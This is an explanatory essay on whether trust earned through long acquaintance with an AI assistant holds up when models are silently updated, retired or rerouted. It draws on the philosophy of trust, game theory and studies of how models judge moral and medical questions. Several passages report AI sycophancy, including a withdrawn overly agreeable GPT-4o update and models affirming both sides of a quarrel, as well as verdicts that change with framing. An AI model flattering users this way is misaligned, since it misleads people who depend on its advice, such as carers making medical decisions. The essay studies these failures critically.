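# Trust built through relationship, and AI systems that change between versions

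## Trust built through acquaintance, and what an AI update changes

People often come to trust someone by dealing with them repeatedly, as a patient comes to trust a family doctor. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of trust between people, but it may now extend to AI assistants. In August 2026 OpenAI said that one billion people used ChatGPT, its conversational assistant, each week, and some of them have consulted it long enough to feel that they know it. However, the software behind such an assistant changes often, and the assistant may keep no record of earlier conversations. It is therefore unclear whether people can trust an assistant through acquaintance at all, and what would have to stay the same for that trust to be well grounded.

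Suppose a woman has spent a year asking the same assistant how to care for her father, who has lived with her since his stroke. She asks about his tablets, his falls, and whether to call a doctor when he is confused in the evening. In the first weeks she checked the answers against the medicine leaflets and the nurse's advice, and they matched. Twice the assistant urged her to ring the doctor when she would rather have waited, and both times the doctor was glad she had called. By spring she had stopped checking. Then one morning a new version replaces the old one under the same name. Its replies are a little shorter and sound a little more certain. That day she asks whether to give her father a missed dose of his blood thinner several hours late. Does the past year give her any reason to act on the answer?

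### Reliance, trust and attachment

Relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. For example, a driver relies on a bridge to hold. If it gives way, she may blame the engineers, but the bridge has not let her down in the way a friend could.

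Trust is reliance on an agent that involves more than predicting what the agent will do, so a failure can count as letting someone down. If a neighbour promises to sit with the carer's father on Thursday and goes fishing instead, the carer has predicted wrongly, and she also has a complaint against him. Philosophers disagree about what trust involves beyond prediction, and their proposals include goodwill, moral obligation and self-interest.

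Trust is warranted when the person has good grounds for it. A couple who leave their child with a sitter they have employed for three years have such grounds, but they would have almost none for leaving the child with a charming stranger, even if they felt just as much trust. Warrant depends on the truster's evidence, whereas Zanotti and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party, roughly that of deserving trust. An employer may therefore have excellent grounds for trusting a bookkeeper who has been stealing for years.

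Attachment is an emotional bond that makes separation or change painful. A woman can dread her brother's move abroad and still refuse to lend him money because she doesn't trust him to repay it. Some users feel attached to a particular AI model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the change painful and thought the replacement inferior. The second complaint is about quality, and it could be true or false regardless of how they felt. Their pain is not evidence either way about whether their trust in the old model was warranted.

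Acquaintance is only one source of trust. A patient brought unconscious into an emergency ward will wake up trusting a surgeon she has never met, because the hospital has a good reputation, the surgeon is licensed and the law punishes negligence. The carer could likewise trust the assistant because of favourable reviews, published test results and the legal duties of the company that runs it. Trust built through relationship rests instead on a person's own repeated dealings with one continuing agent. The carer's dealings with the assistant give her evidence that no published test contains, because they concern her father, her questions and her way of putting them. But they are a small sample, and she will have counted as successes any wrong answers that happened to do no harm.

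Zanotti and colleagues describe a two-stage account of how repeated dealings turn into trust, which Ferrario and co-authors developed for physicians who use medical AI. At first a physician relies on the system but keeps revising her beliefs about its performance as she uses it and talks to experts and other users. On this account, she trusts the system once she stops revising those beliefs and still relies on it. Many philosophers would deny that relying on a system without monitoring it is enough for trust in the full sense. Still, the account fits what happened to the carer in spring, and it shows that the timing of an update matters because the assistant changes after the carer has stopped the monitoring that might have caught the change.

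*Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust and vigilance towards AI, recommends that people in her position be ready to suspend their unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. On its account, they should not actively search for such signs, because doing so would be incompatible with trusting. This safeguard works only if there are signs to notice, and an update that changed the assistant's medical judgement but not its manner would give her none.

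### The parts of an AI system

"The assistant" refers to several parts, and the company that trains and runs the system (the provider) can change most of them separately.

The central part is the model, a network that produces the answers. Its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed in training, determine how it responds to a given text. The weights change when developers train the model further or replace it with a newly trained one, but not when people talk to it. Each released state of the model is called a version. Many people can use the same version at once, and each running use of it in a single conversation is called an instance.

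Instructions are text that the provider places before the user's first message, often called a "system prompt". A provider can change the assistant's manner by editing these instructions, without changing the model's weights. An entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dated January 22, 2026 describes a new system prompt meant to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

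A model can take account of what the user wrote ten minutes ago because the system feeds the earlier exchange back in with each new message. Stored memory works similarly across conversations, with the system keeping notes or past chats outside the model and supplying them again later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* make clear that in ChatGPT this memory belongs to the user's account, and Quartz (2026) reported that a feature showing which stored items shaped an answer would work across every model in the product. The carer's notes about her father's allergies can therefore outlast the model that first used them.

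Filters check users' requests and a model's answers in real time. Anthropic describes two of its products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, as "the same underlying model", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. The same weights can therefore behave differently for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists both protections trained into GPT-5.6 and real-time checks that run alongside it, so a user can't tell from a refusal which of them caused it.

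Routing determines which model answers a given message. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its slower reasoning models. It said it would now send them to an updated GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to the system. Usage limits can also cause a switch. On one subscription, a user who exhausts the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continues automatically on GPT-5.6. If the carer writes in despair at three in the morning, the reply may come from a model that has never answered her in the daytime. She can ask which model is active, but she might not think to.

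### What survives which change

Starting a new conversation clears the text of the previous one but doesn't change the model's weights or instructions. If the provider offers stored memory and the user has turned it on, some information from earlier conversations carries over. Otherwise, the new instance has no record of the carer's conversations from the year before.

A silent update changes the system under an unchanged name, with no notice in the conversation itself, though the provider may well announce it elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant further to recognise distress better and kept the name. Three more entries in its release notes, from February, March and May 2026, describe changes to the tone and style of existing models without specifying whether new weights or new instructions produced them. Explanations sometimes come late. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced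 the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer at two settings and, by mistake, at a third, the one for extended thought. The note explaining this and reporting the repair is dated February 4. The most relevant case for someone seeking advice is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its latest update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model, because the answers had become overly agreeable. An assistant with that fault might have told the carer that she was right to wait.

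One name can cover two versions at the same time. OpenAI announced a change to GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) but left the version in its work and coding products unchanged.

A change to a named new version is at least visible to anyone who reads the label, though many people never choose it. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved users whose setting was "Latest" to it and left those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol on that model. People on free accounts get the default, which became GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, as TechInformed reported, then GPT-5.5 Instant in May and GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Anthropic also changed the default on its free plan, according to its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

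A conversation can continue after the model it began with is retired. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on their successors. On a help page, OpenAI warns users of older chats that "outputs may differ when you continue them". So the carer could open her thread from a year ago, find its text unchanged, and receive the next reply from a different model.

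| Part | New conversation | Silent update | Named new version | Retirement of the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | May change | New | Old ones leave service |
| Instructions | Same | May change | May change | Successor's apply |
| Conversation text | Starts empty | Stays | Stays | Stays; successor continues it |
| Stored memory | Stays, if switched on | Usually stays | Usually stays | Usually stays |
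| Filters | Same | May change | May change | Successor's apply |
| Routing | Same rules, though another model may answer | May change | May point to the new version | Points to the successor |

Retiring an AI model need not mean deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also acknowledged that each Claude model has a "unique character" and that some users find a particular model more useful or compelling than its more capable successors. Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number, so most users cannot reach an old model even though it still exists. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic formally retired it but keeps it available to paying subscribers, and has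 not promised to do the same for every later model.

### The pace of replacement

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the dates on which the company withdraws its models from developers who build products on them. The table covers retirements dated 2026. The first date in each row comes from the model's technical name, and the last column is calculated from that date.

| Claude model | Date in name | Notice given | Retirement | Approximate span |
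|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2025 | Oct 28, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 12 months |
| Haiku 3.5 | Oct 22, 2024 | Dec 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 16 months |
| Haiku 3 | Mar 7, 2024 | Feb 19, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 13 months |
| Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Jun 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12 months |
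| Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14 months |

Models from 2024 lasted up to two years, and those from 2025 little more than one. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less.

Models can leave ChatGPT sooner than they become unavailable to developers. The version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 remains available to developers until December 11, 2026, but GPT-5 left ChatGPT in February 2026, after about six months. GPT-5.6 Sol entered ChatGPT on July 9, 2026 and leaves on December 23, according to KultureGeek's *GPT-6.2 devient disponible dans ChatGPT après Work et Codex*. Some models last longer. Paying users could keep o3, a model from April 2025, until late August 2026 if they selected it in the settings. But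 a person who uses the default for a year, as the carer did, has almost certainly talked to several models.

### The argument against trust from past dealings

These facts suggest an argument that the carer's year should count for nothing:

1. Past dealings warrant trust in an agent only if the agent that a person relies on now is continuous, in the respects that earned the trust, with the agent she dealt with before.
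2. AI systems that do not remember, and whose providers replace the models behind them, lack that continuity.
3. So past dealings do not warrant trust in such systems.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is hard to deny. If a family doctor's twin sister quietly took over the practice, a patient who had known the doctor for twenty years would still know little about her sister. But the premise requires continuity only in the qualities that earned the trust. Suppose the same doctor lost all memory of her patients overnight but kept her skill and her conscience. Her patients would have to explain their histories again, but they would still have reason to trust her diagnoses.

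Premise 2 is much less secure, because it combines two failures that can occur separately. A system may have fixed weights and no memory, or a full memory and new weights. The premise also assumes that continuity is a single thing a system either has or lacks, but the carer came to trust the assistant in several ways. She expects it to have the facts about her father to hand, and stored memory may preserve these through any number of new versions. She expects it to judge well when to call a doctor, which depends mainly on its weights and instructions, and an unannounced update can change either. She may also think that it cares what happens to her father, though it is doubtful whether any version gave her grounds for that. Premise 2 might be true for one of these kinds of trust and false for another, so it has to be tested separately for each.

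The conclusion also applies only to warrant that comes from past dealings with the system. The carer could still have grounds for trust in test results or in the law. She may also have been dealing with the company, since the same company chose each new version, tested it and decided when to release it. If the company is partly responsible for her good year, some of her trust might properly belong to it, and that trust could still have a basis after the model is replaced, because the company can remain the same.

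## Learning how an agent judges by dealing with it

The carer may have learned over the year how the assistant judges. If so, its past answers are evidence about its future ones. How well justified her trust is depends on how many answers she has seen and how closely her past questions resemble the ones she will ask next.

### Predictability, dependability and faith

*Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) is a well-known psychological account of how couples come to trust each other through their dealings. It divides trust into three components, which it presents as a progression that couples go through. Predictability concerns a partner's specific behaviour and rests on how consistent it has been. For example, a wife may know that her husband always rings when he will be late. Dependability concerns the partner's qualities. Once the wife thinks of her husband as an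 honest man, she expects him to be honest about money too. Faith is confidence that he will go on caring for her in circumstances that neither of them has met, such as a long illness, and past evidence can't fully support it.

The evidence for a progression is weak. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, calls the original study "seriously under-powered". Campbell and Camanto (2025), in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, compared 387 people in relationships of under six months with 460 people in relationships of over five years. Both groups reported equally high trust on all three components, with those in newer relationships slightly higher if anything. But these scores measure how much trust people feel, and a couple in their third month may feel as sure of each other as a couple in their tenth year with much less reason to. The three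 components are still useful for sorting the reasons for trust.

Bonnie Muir, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, applied them to machines in 1987. On her account, an operator first learns whether a machine does the same thing under the same conditions. With enough experience, the operator comes to see the machine as dependable, attributing its good record to lasting properties rather than luck. The operator also needs faith, because the plant may enter a state they have never seen the machine handle. Later experiments tested Muir's model on operators of a simulated process plant. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

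Predictability and dependability apply to machines fairly easily, but faith means something different. A wife has faith in her husband's motives, while the operator has faith that the machine will work in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Whether an AI system has motives that could be good or bad is disputed, but the carer can have the operator's kind of faith without resolving that dispute.

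### Why conflicts of interest are informative

Balliet and Van Lange note that some definitions of trust emphasise predictability, and others the expectation of benevolent motives when interests conflict. That expectation is hard to test in everyday dealings, because a devoted partner and a selfish one will both do small favours.

Shallcross and Simpson, in *Trust and Responsiveness in Strain-Test Situations*, give the example of Sally, who is offered a wonderful job on the other side of the country. Her partner Harry would have to uproot his life to go with her. If he agrees, she learns that he will make a large sacrifice for her, which she could not have learned from years of pleasant weekends. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999), in *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships*, call such occasions "diagnostic situations". They followed dating and married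 couples over time and found that people came to trust partners whom they saw setting aside their own interests for the relationship.

A major sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of a friend's devotion than a routine favour. Suppose a devoted friend would do a routine favour 95% of the time and a selfish one 90% of the time. Each favour then multiplies the odds that the friend is devoted by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a devoted friend would make a major sacrifice 80% of the time and a selfish one 20% of the time, each sacrifice multiplies those odds by four. Two sacrifices multiply them by sixteen, which would take about 51 routine favours. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the occasions are independent, but any figures with this pattern give a similar result.

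However, people who already trust someone may misread these occasions. Shallcross and Simpson filmed 92 couples while each partner in turn asked the other for a large sacrifice. The more trusting partners thought the responses they received were more accommodating than trained observers judged them to be. Trust that began with good evidence can therefore affect how a person reads later evidence.

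People learn about an assistant's judgement from occasions when the right answer differs from the welcome one. The carer has had two such occasions, when the assistant urged her to ring the doctor and she would rather have waited. These are good evidence that it doesn't simply tell her what she wants to hear. They are weaker evidence of medical judgement, because a system that recommended a doctor in every uncertain case would have given the same advice. To rule that out, she would need a case where the assistant advised her against ringing and turned out to be right.

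### Judgement without rules

Knowing someone well barely helps to predict what they will do when a rule settles it. The carer doesn't need to know her pharmacist well to predict that he will refuse to sell her a prescription drug without a prescription. But whether she should ring the doctor about her father's confusion one evening depends on how confused he is, whether he has a fever, how he was last week, and how he would cope with a night in hospital. No written guidance covers how to weigh all of these, so the best way to find out how an adviser weighs them is to look at what the adviser has said before.

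Moral philosophers have argued over whether anyone can trust an agent who always judges case by case. Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. He holds that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. For example, pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

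Brad Hooker objected in his 2000 essay *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* that such an agent would be too unpredictable to trust. People have to rely on each other to keep promises and refrain from harm, and they can because they expect others to accept principles about promising and harm. The carer can plan around her neighbour's promise to sit with her father on Thursday if he believes that promises bind him unless something serious outweighs them. If he is a particularist, she can't tell in advance whether he will decide on Thursday that the promise gives him no reason at all to come.

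Dancy replied that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. An agent who responds well to reasons will respond to the ones present, and others who see those reasons can often predict the response. He also allowed that some considerations, which could include promises, count by default unless there is a special explanation for why they don't. Principles alone also don't make people reliable, since a person of principle may apply a rule rigidly where it does harm.

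Dancy's reply works only if the agent does respond well to reasons, and we don't know that about a stranger. So Hooker's argument has considerable force where people have only each other's principles to go on, but it is much weaker between old acquaintances. A man may know exactly how his grandmother will take the news of his divorce, though neither of them could state a principle from which her reaction follows. He is reasoning from how she took his brother's divorce and many other things.

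Past judgements can therefore fill the gap, on two conditions. The new case has to resemble the old ones in the respects that matter to the agent, and the agent has to respond to those respects in the same way each time. Hooker could say that a truly new case fails the first condition and that only a principle would help there, but it is often just as unclear how the principle applies to such a case. The second condition is more troublesome for an AI system, because its verdicts may depend on incidental details of how each question was worded. If they do, we can't use even a hundred of them to predict how it will judge the next case.

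### What millions of users could know

In one way, an unchanged version of an AI model is much easier to study than a friend, because the same weights answer millions of people at once. A friend deals with perhaps a few hundred people, who meet him at different ages and in different moods.

Suppose the carer has checked 300 answers and found no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, which is to divide three by the number of trials, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If users together had checked three million answers and found no mistakes, the same rule would put the limit at one in a million. Both conclusions assume that the checks would have caught every mistake, that mistakes occur independently, and that future questions resemble past ones. The last assumption is more plausible for the carer's own sample, because every question in it was about her father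 or someone like him.

Few people learn how the advice they received turned out, and fewer report it. The pooled evidence also reaches the carer through other people, as a friend's reputation would, so it is not strictly part of her acquaintance with the assistant. But it can correct the impression she has formed, because researchers can put the same question to one version in a dozen different ways, and she sees only the answer to her own phrasing.

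### Flattery and the user's sample

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to align their answers with the user's stated views. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was an extreme case, but milder forms are common. Sycophancy distorts the carer's evidence about the assistant's judgment. She could catch some random mistakes by comparing the assistant's answers with her own opinion, but she will miss mistakes that agree with it.

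*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites a finding by Myra Cheng and colleagues that models given opposing accounts of the same personal conflict affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. Two sisters who have fallen out over their father's care could each describe the quarrel to the same assistant, hear that she was right, and conclude that the assistant is a fair judge.

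Models don't agree with everything, however. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. They recorded each model's answer, then reminded the model of it and presented an argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale. When that position was no more than two steps from the model's own, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more steps away, they moved only 7% to 24%. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 shifted over a wider range of distances than older ones, but resisted more sharply beyond that range.

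Some of this movement may be reasonable, since a good argument should have some effect, and Wang and Koch warn against treating every change of mind as surrender. But it also distorts the sample of judgements a user sees, and someone whose views are close to the model's gets a less accurate picture than someone who disagrees with it sharply. She will receive many small concessions and hardly notice them, so she may come to think that she and the model judge alike when she is partly hearing her own judgement back.

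The distortion may also differ between topics. When Wang and Koch repeated the test with factual questions, three of the four models showed no significant effect of distance. So the carer's experience of asking about tablets may be a better guide than her experience of asking whether she is being fair to her sister. In either case, she learns most from the answers she got before she revealed what she hoped to hear.

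### Are the verdicts stable enough to learn?

Even a model that never flattered anyone would be hard to get to know if its verdicts changed with trivial features of the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each dilemma in eleven ways. Some versions changed a minor detail, such as the weather, some changed the point of view, and some added a sentence meant to sway the reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or declined to give a verdict.

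The researchers also varied the protocol, meaning how they asked for the verdict, without changing the story. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed. Its last three rows come from a smaller set of 100 unaltered dilemmas.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the same text again | 8.3% |
| A minor detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
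| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Open-ended advice, with no verdict requested | 55.0% |

Minor edits made no more difference than asking the same question again, but changing the point of view made a large difference. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after minor edits but changed with the point of view. Across a larger sample that included rewritten dilemmas, the protocols that required a definite verdict produced matching verdicts only 67.6% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a change of point of view can subtly alter what a story implies about people's intentions, so some of the changed verdicts may be defensible. A verdict that changes because the same instructions were moved to a different place is harder to defend.

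The last row matters most for ordinary users, who seldom ask for a verdict from a fixed list. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9.2% when they gave open-ended advice. Another model sorted the open-ended answers into verdicts, which adds some error, but the gap is wide. A user who chats with an assistant about her quarrels may never see the harsher judgements that the same weights produce under other instructions.

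Verdicts were also least stable in the cases where knowing an adviser well ought to help most. The rewritings changed a model's verdict 8.9% of the time when it had blamed only the other party, and 54% of the time when it had found no one at fault. Verdicts on clear cases are more stable, but the carer hardly needs to know an adviser for long to predict those.

These four models are now old. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested sixteen models, several of them newer, with a simpler change. They asked each model to agree or disagree with a proposal and with its negation in fourteen dilemmas. In one, a poor repairman whose daughter needs surgery could easily rob a store. A model that agrees that he should rob it ought to disagree that he should not. Two further wordings set the act against a goal, such as saving the daughter.

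Elkins and Chun summarise the result in a Negation Sensitivity Index,

NSI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*),

where *P*(*f*) is the share of answers that appear to endorse the act under wording *f*. A model that ignores the wording scores 0, and one that reverses completely scores 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Four small models with publicly available weights did worst as a group. They appeared to endorse the acts 24% of the time when the proposal was positive and 77% of the time when it contained "not". For the American commercial models the same change raised the figure from 25% to 34%.

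"Appeared" matters because the method counts disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as support for robbery. When human coders read a sample of the responses, they found that 39 of the 102 the method had counted as endorsements were not endorsements. The true swings are therefore likely to be smaller. The average index was also lower for medical dilemmas (0.36) than for financial ones (0.65), but each figure rests on only two dilemmas, so the difference offers the carer little reassurance.

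Letting a model reason before it answers may help. Elkins and Chun found an index of 0.20 for the reasoning variant of Grok 4.1 and 0.47 for the other variant. But the reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

A person may still be able to get to know a single version. Human judgement also depends on wording, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed decades ago, and people still learn what to expect of their friends. Given the same text three times, GPT-4.1 returned the same verdict every time in 96.1% of cases. The carer also writes in the first person, in her own style and usually about the same man, rather than varying her questions as a researcher would. She may therefore have learned quite accurately how the assistant responds to questions asked in her usual way, but she has learned much less about how it judges the situation itself.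 If her brother takes over for a week and describes the same evening differently, her year of experience will be less useful to him than she might suppose.

### Sameness of dispositions

Trust built this way requires the assistant's dispositions to stay the same. It has to keep giving the same sort of answer to the sort of question the carer asks, worded the way she words it. It doesn't have to remember her, because the evidence she relies on is in her own memory. For the same reason, patients could still trust the family doctor's diagnoses if the doctor had forgotten who they were.

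Keeping the same weights is not enough to preserve dispositions, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed more than a fifth of the verdicts just by moving the instructions. It may not be necessary either. A successor with new weights could in principle judge the same way, and testing is how to find out whether it does. If it judges differently, stored memory can't make up for the difference. A successor could have every note about the carer's father and still advise her to wait on an evening when the old version would have told her to ring.

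## Incentive, commitment and the possibility of betrayal

The AI system's record of good answers helps the carer predict its next one, much as a barometer helps a sailor predict the weather. If trust involves more than prediction, it must also depend on why the other party acts as expected. A friend may keep the carer's secret because he wants the friendship to last, because he wishes her well, or because he promised. Philosophers have based theories of trust between people on each of these reasons, but none of the theories fits an AI system easily.

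### An interest in continuing

The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, explained most trust by self-interest. Suppose the carer minds her neighbour's children on Saturdays, and he sits with her father on Thursdays. The neighbour wants the arrangement to last, so he has his own reason to look after her father well. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the central line from his 2002 book: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

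On this view, past dealings matter because they show what the other person has at stake, but there are other ways to learn this. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) described repeated, close relationships as only one source of the knowledge that trust needs. For example, the carer might learn from another parent that the neighbour has nobody else to mind his children.

A simple game shows when such an interest is strong enough. In each round the carer decides whether to leave her father with the neighbour. The neighbour gains 1 if he takes good care of her father and 2 if he goes to the pub instead. If he goes to the pub, she finds out and never asks him again, so he gains nothing afterwards. She would rather stay at home than leave her father with someone who neglects him. After each round the arrangement continues with probability *d*. Otherwise it ends for some outside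 reason, such as a move to another town.

A neighbour who always honours her trust can expect a total of

1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

If he betrays her, he gets 2. Honouring her trust is worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is at least as much when *d* is at least 1/2. At *d* = 0.9, honouring is worth 10, so he has good reason to do it. If *d* falls to 0.4, it is worth only about 1.67 and he betrays her.

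The more someone can gain by betrayal, the longer the future needed to deter it. If betrayal yields *b* instead of 2, then *d* must be at least 1 − 1/*b*, which is 0.95 when *b* is 20. Hardin illustrates this by asking whom anyone would sell a house to if the buyer's promise to make large monthly payments for twenty years were legally unenforceable.

The arrangement fails if both of them know which round is the last. Suppose it will end after the tenth Thursday. On that evening the neighbour has no later rounds to protect, so he takes 2 rather than 1. The carer foresees this and doesn't ask him. But then he has nothing to protect on the ninth Thursday either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier Thursday, back to the first. eCampusOntario's *Whatever Happened to the Prisoners?* applies this reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to inform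 on the other, and adds that the game changes when the players don't know how many rounds there will be. The reasoning assumes that the neighbour cares only about his own gains, and that both of them know this.

### What a retirement date changes

Anthropic will retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026. If the model were a player in this game, its users should have stopped trusting it when the company announced the date.

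The model gains nothing when a user returns, and its weights stay the same either way. The announced retirement date therefore removes no incentive to be honest, because the model had no incentive of this kind to begin with. If its honesty did depend on future rewards from the user, the trouble would have begun long before any retirement, since each conversation may be the last. This also means the carer can't assume the assistant will be careful because it wants to keep her.

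Developers may reward a model during training for answers that people like. Those past rewards help explain how the model behaves now, but they give it nothing to lose today. A model might also answer differently if its instructions mentioned its retirement. Researchers could discover such a disposition by testing, but the payoffs in the game give no reason to expect it.

Experimenters have studied trust in AI systems using games in which a player sends money to an AI, which decides how much to return. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), who describe such a game in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. The amount that people send may still show how far they trust the system, but the amount it returns is poor evidence that it has any interest in their continuing to deal with it.

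Some human trust also survives when people know the relationship will end. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier considered a parent who knows that he or his child will die within ten years. This doesn't change what he owes the child while both are alive, because parental responsibility doesn't depend on getting something in return. A model's retirement date would likewise be harmless if its good conduct came from something like character.

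Hardin accepted that trust can rest on a person's character or moral commitments, but he thought this much rarer than trust based on interest. He observed that one person often trusts a man whom another distrusts. One of them would have to be mistaken if trustworthiness were a matter of character, but both may be right if it is a matter of interest, because a man can have good reason to deal fairly with a regular customer and none to deal fairly with a tourist. A model has no equivalent of a regular customer, because the same weights answer the carer and a stranger. If it gives her sound advice, the explanation can't be that it values her more.

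### The provider's interest in continued use

The provider gains when the carer comes back, especially if she pays a subscription, so it may have the incentive that the model lacks. But a company with a billion weekly users can hardly value its relationship with each of them as the neighbour values his with the carer, and Hardin held that nobody can have vast numbers of such relationships. He wanted shops to be competent, which included understanding that they needed customers to return, but he did not think that he trusted them.

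Wanting to keep the carer as a customer is also different from wanting to keep her father well. Both are reasons to give good advice when she would notice bad advice and leave, but they can conflict when bad advice pleases her, or when the harm appears months later and looks like his illness progressing.

The game can be adjusted to show how much this matters. Suppose the trusted party can cut corners in every round, gaining 2 each time, and the carer notices any one lapse with probability *q*. The relationship then survives a lapse with probability *d*(1 − *q*), so cutting corners is worth 2/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) in total. Honouring pays at least as well only if

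*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If she always notices, the threshold for the chance of continuing is 1/2, as before. If she notices one lapse in ten, it rises to about 0.91, and if she never notices, no chance below 1 is enough. The carer who stopped checking in spring therefore weakened the incentive that might have protected her. A real provider also has reasons to avoid harm that do not come from its relationship with her, such as the law and other users who do check.

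Baier described a similar mixture of motives in a shopkeeper. A customer may rely on his concern for profit to make him guard against poisoned food, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while this costs him nothing. She proposed a test for whether such a relationship is morally decent. Each party relies on some quality in the other, and the relationship is corrupt to the extent that this quality would weaken if the person who has it knew about this reliance. A wife who realises that her husband counts on her fear of him will start looking for ways to escape his power. If he counts on her love for their children, her knowing this will probably do no damage.

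The carer could apply this test to the provider. If the provider's income from her depends on her finding the advice useful, it could tell her so without losing anything. If it depends on her loneliness at night, or on her failure to notice when the assistant flatters her, telling her would give her a reason to leave. Baier did not offer this as the only test, and she admitted that it assumes people have a normal amount of pride. It is still useful here because it doesn't require the provider to be selfless.

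### Goodwill and being counted on

Baier thought that trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep those habits for their sake.

She also described trust as letting someone take care of something one values, with some discretion over how to do it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. Discretion makes help valuable because the parents can't foresee everything the child will need. It also makes abuse hard to detect, since an adviser can pass off carelessness or malice as an honest judgement that turned out badly. The carer gives the assistant this discretion when she asks about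 the late dose and acts on the answer without checking it.

Goodwill does not have to be directed at a particular person. A night nurse who has never met the carer's father can still wish him well because she cares about patients in general. If a model can have goodwill, it is presumably of this general kind, which would not require remembering anyone. But the family can learn little from the night nurse's kindness about the nurse who relieves her in the morning. Similarly, the carer's limited evidence of goodwill comes from versions that have already answered her, so she can learn little from it about later ones.

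Karen Jones (1996) thought trust required more than a kind disposition. As *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) summarises her view, someone who trusts another person expects him to be favourably moved by the thought that she is counting on him. The neighbour may feel like staying at home on Thursday but come anyway because he knows the carer has planned her day around him.

An assistant can respond to the carer's dependence in this way only if some text about it reaches the model. If she writes that she can't reach a doctor before morning and will do whatever it advises, the answer may well become more cautious, and a researcher could check by sending the same question with and without that sentence. But she has probably never mentioned that she stopped checking in spring, which a friend would have noticed, and without stored memory a new conversation contains no sign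 of it. Stored memory could pass the fact on to a successor, though the successor might not take it into account.

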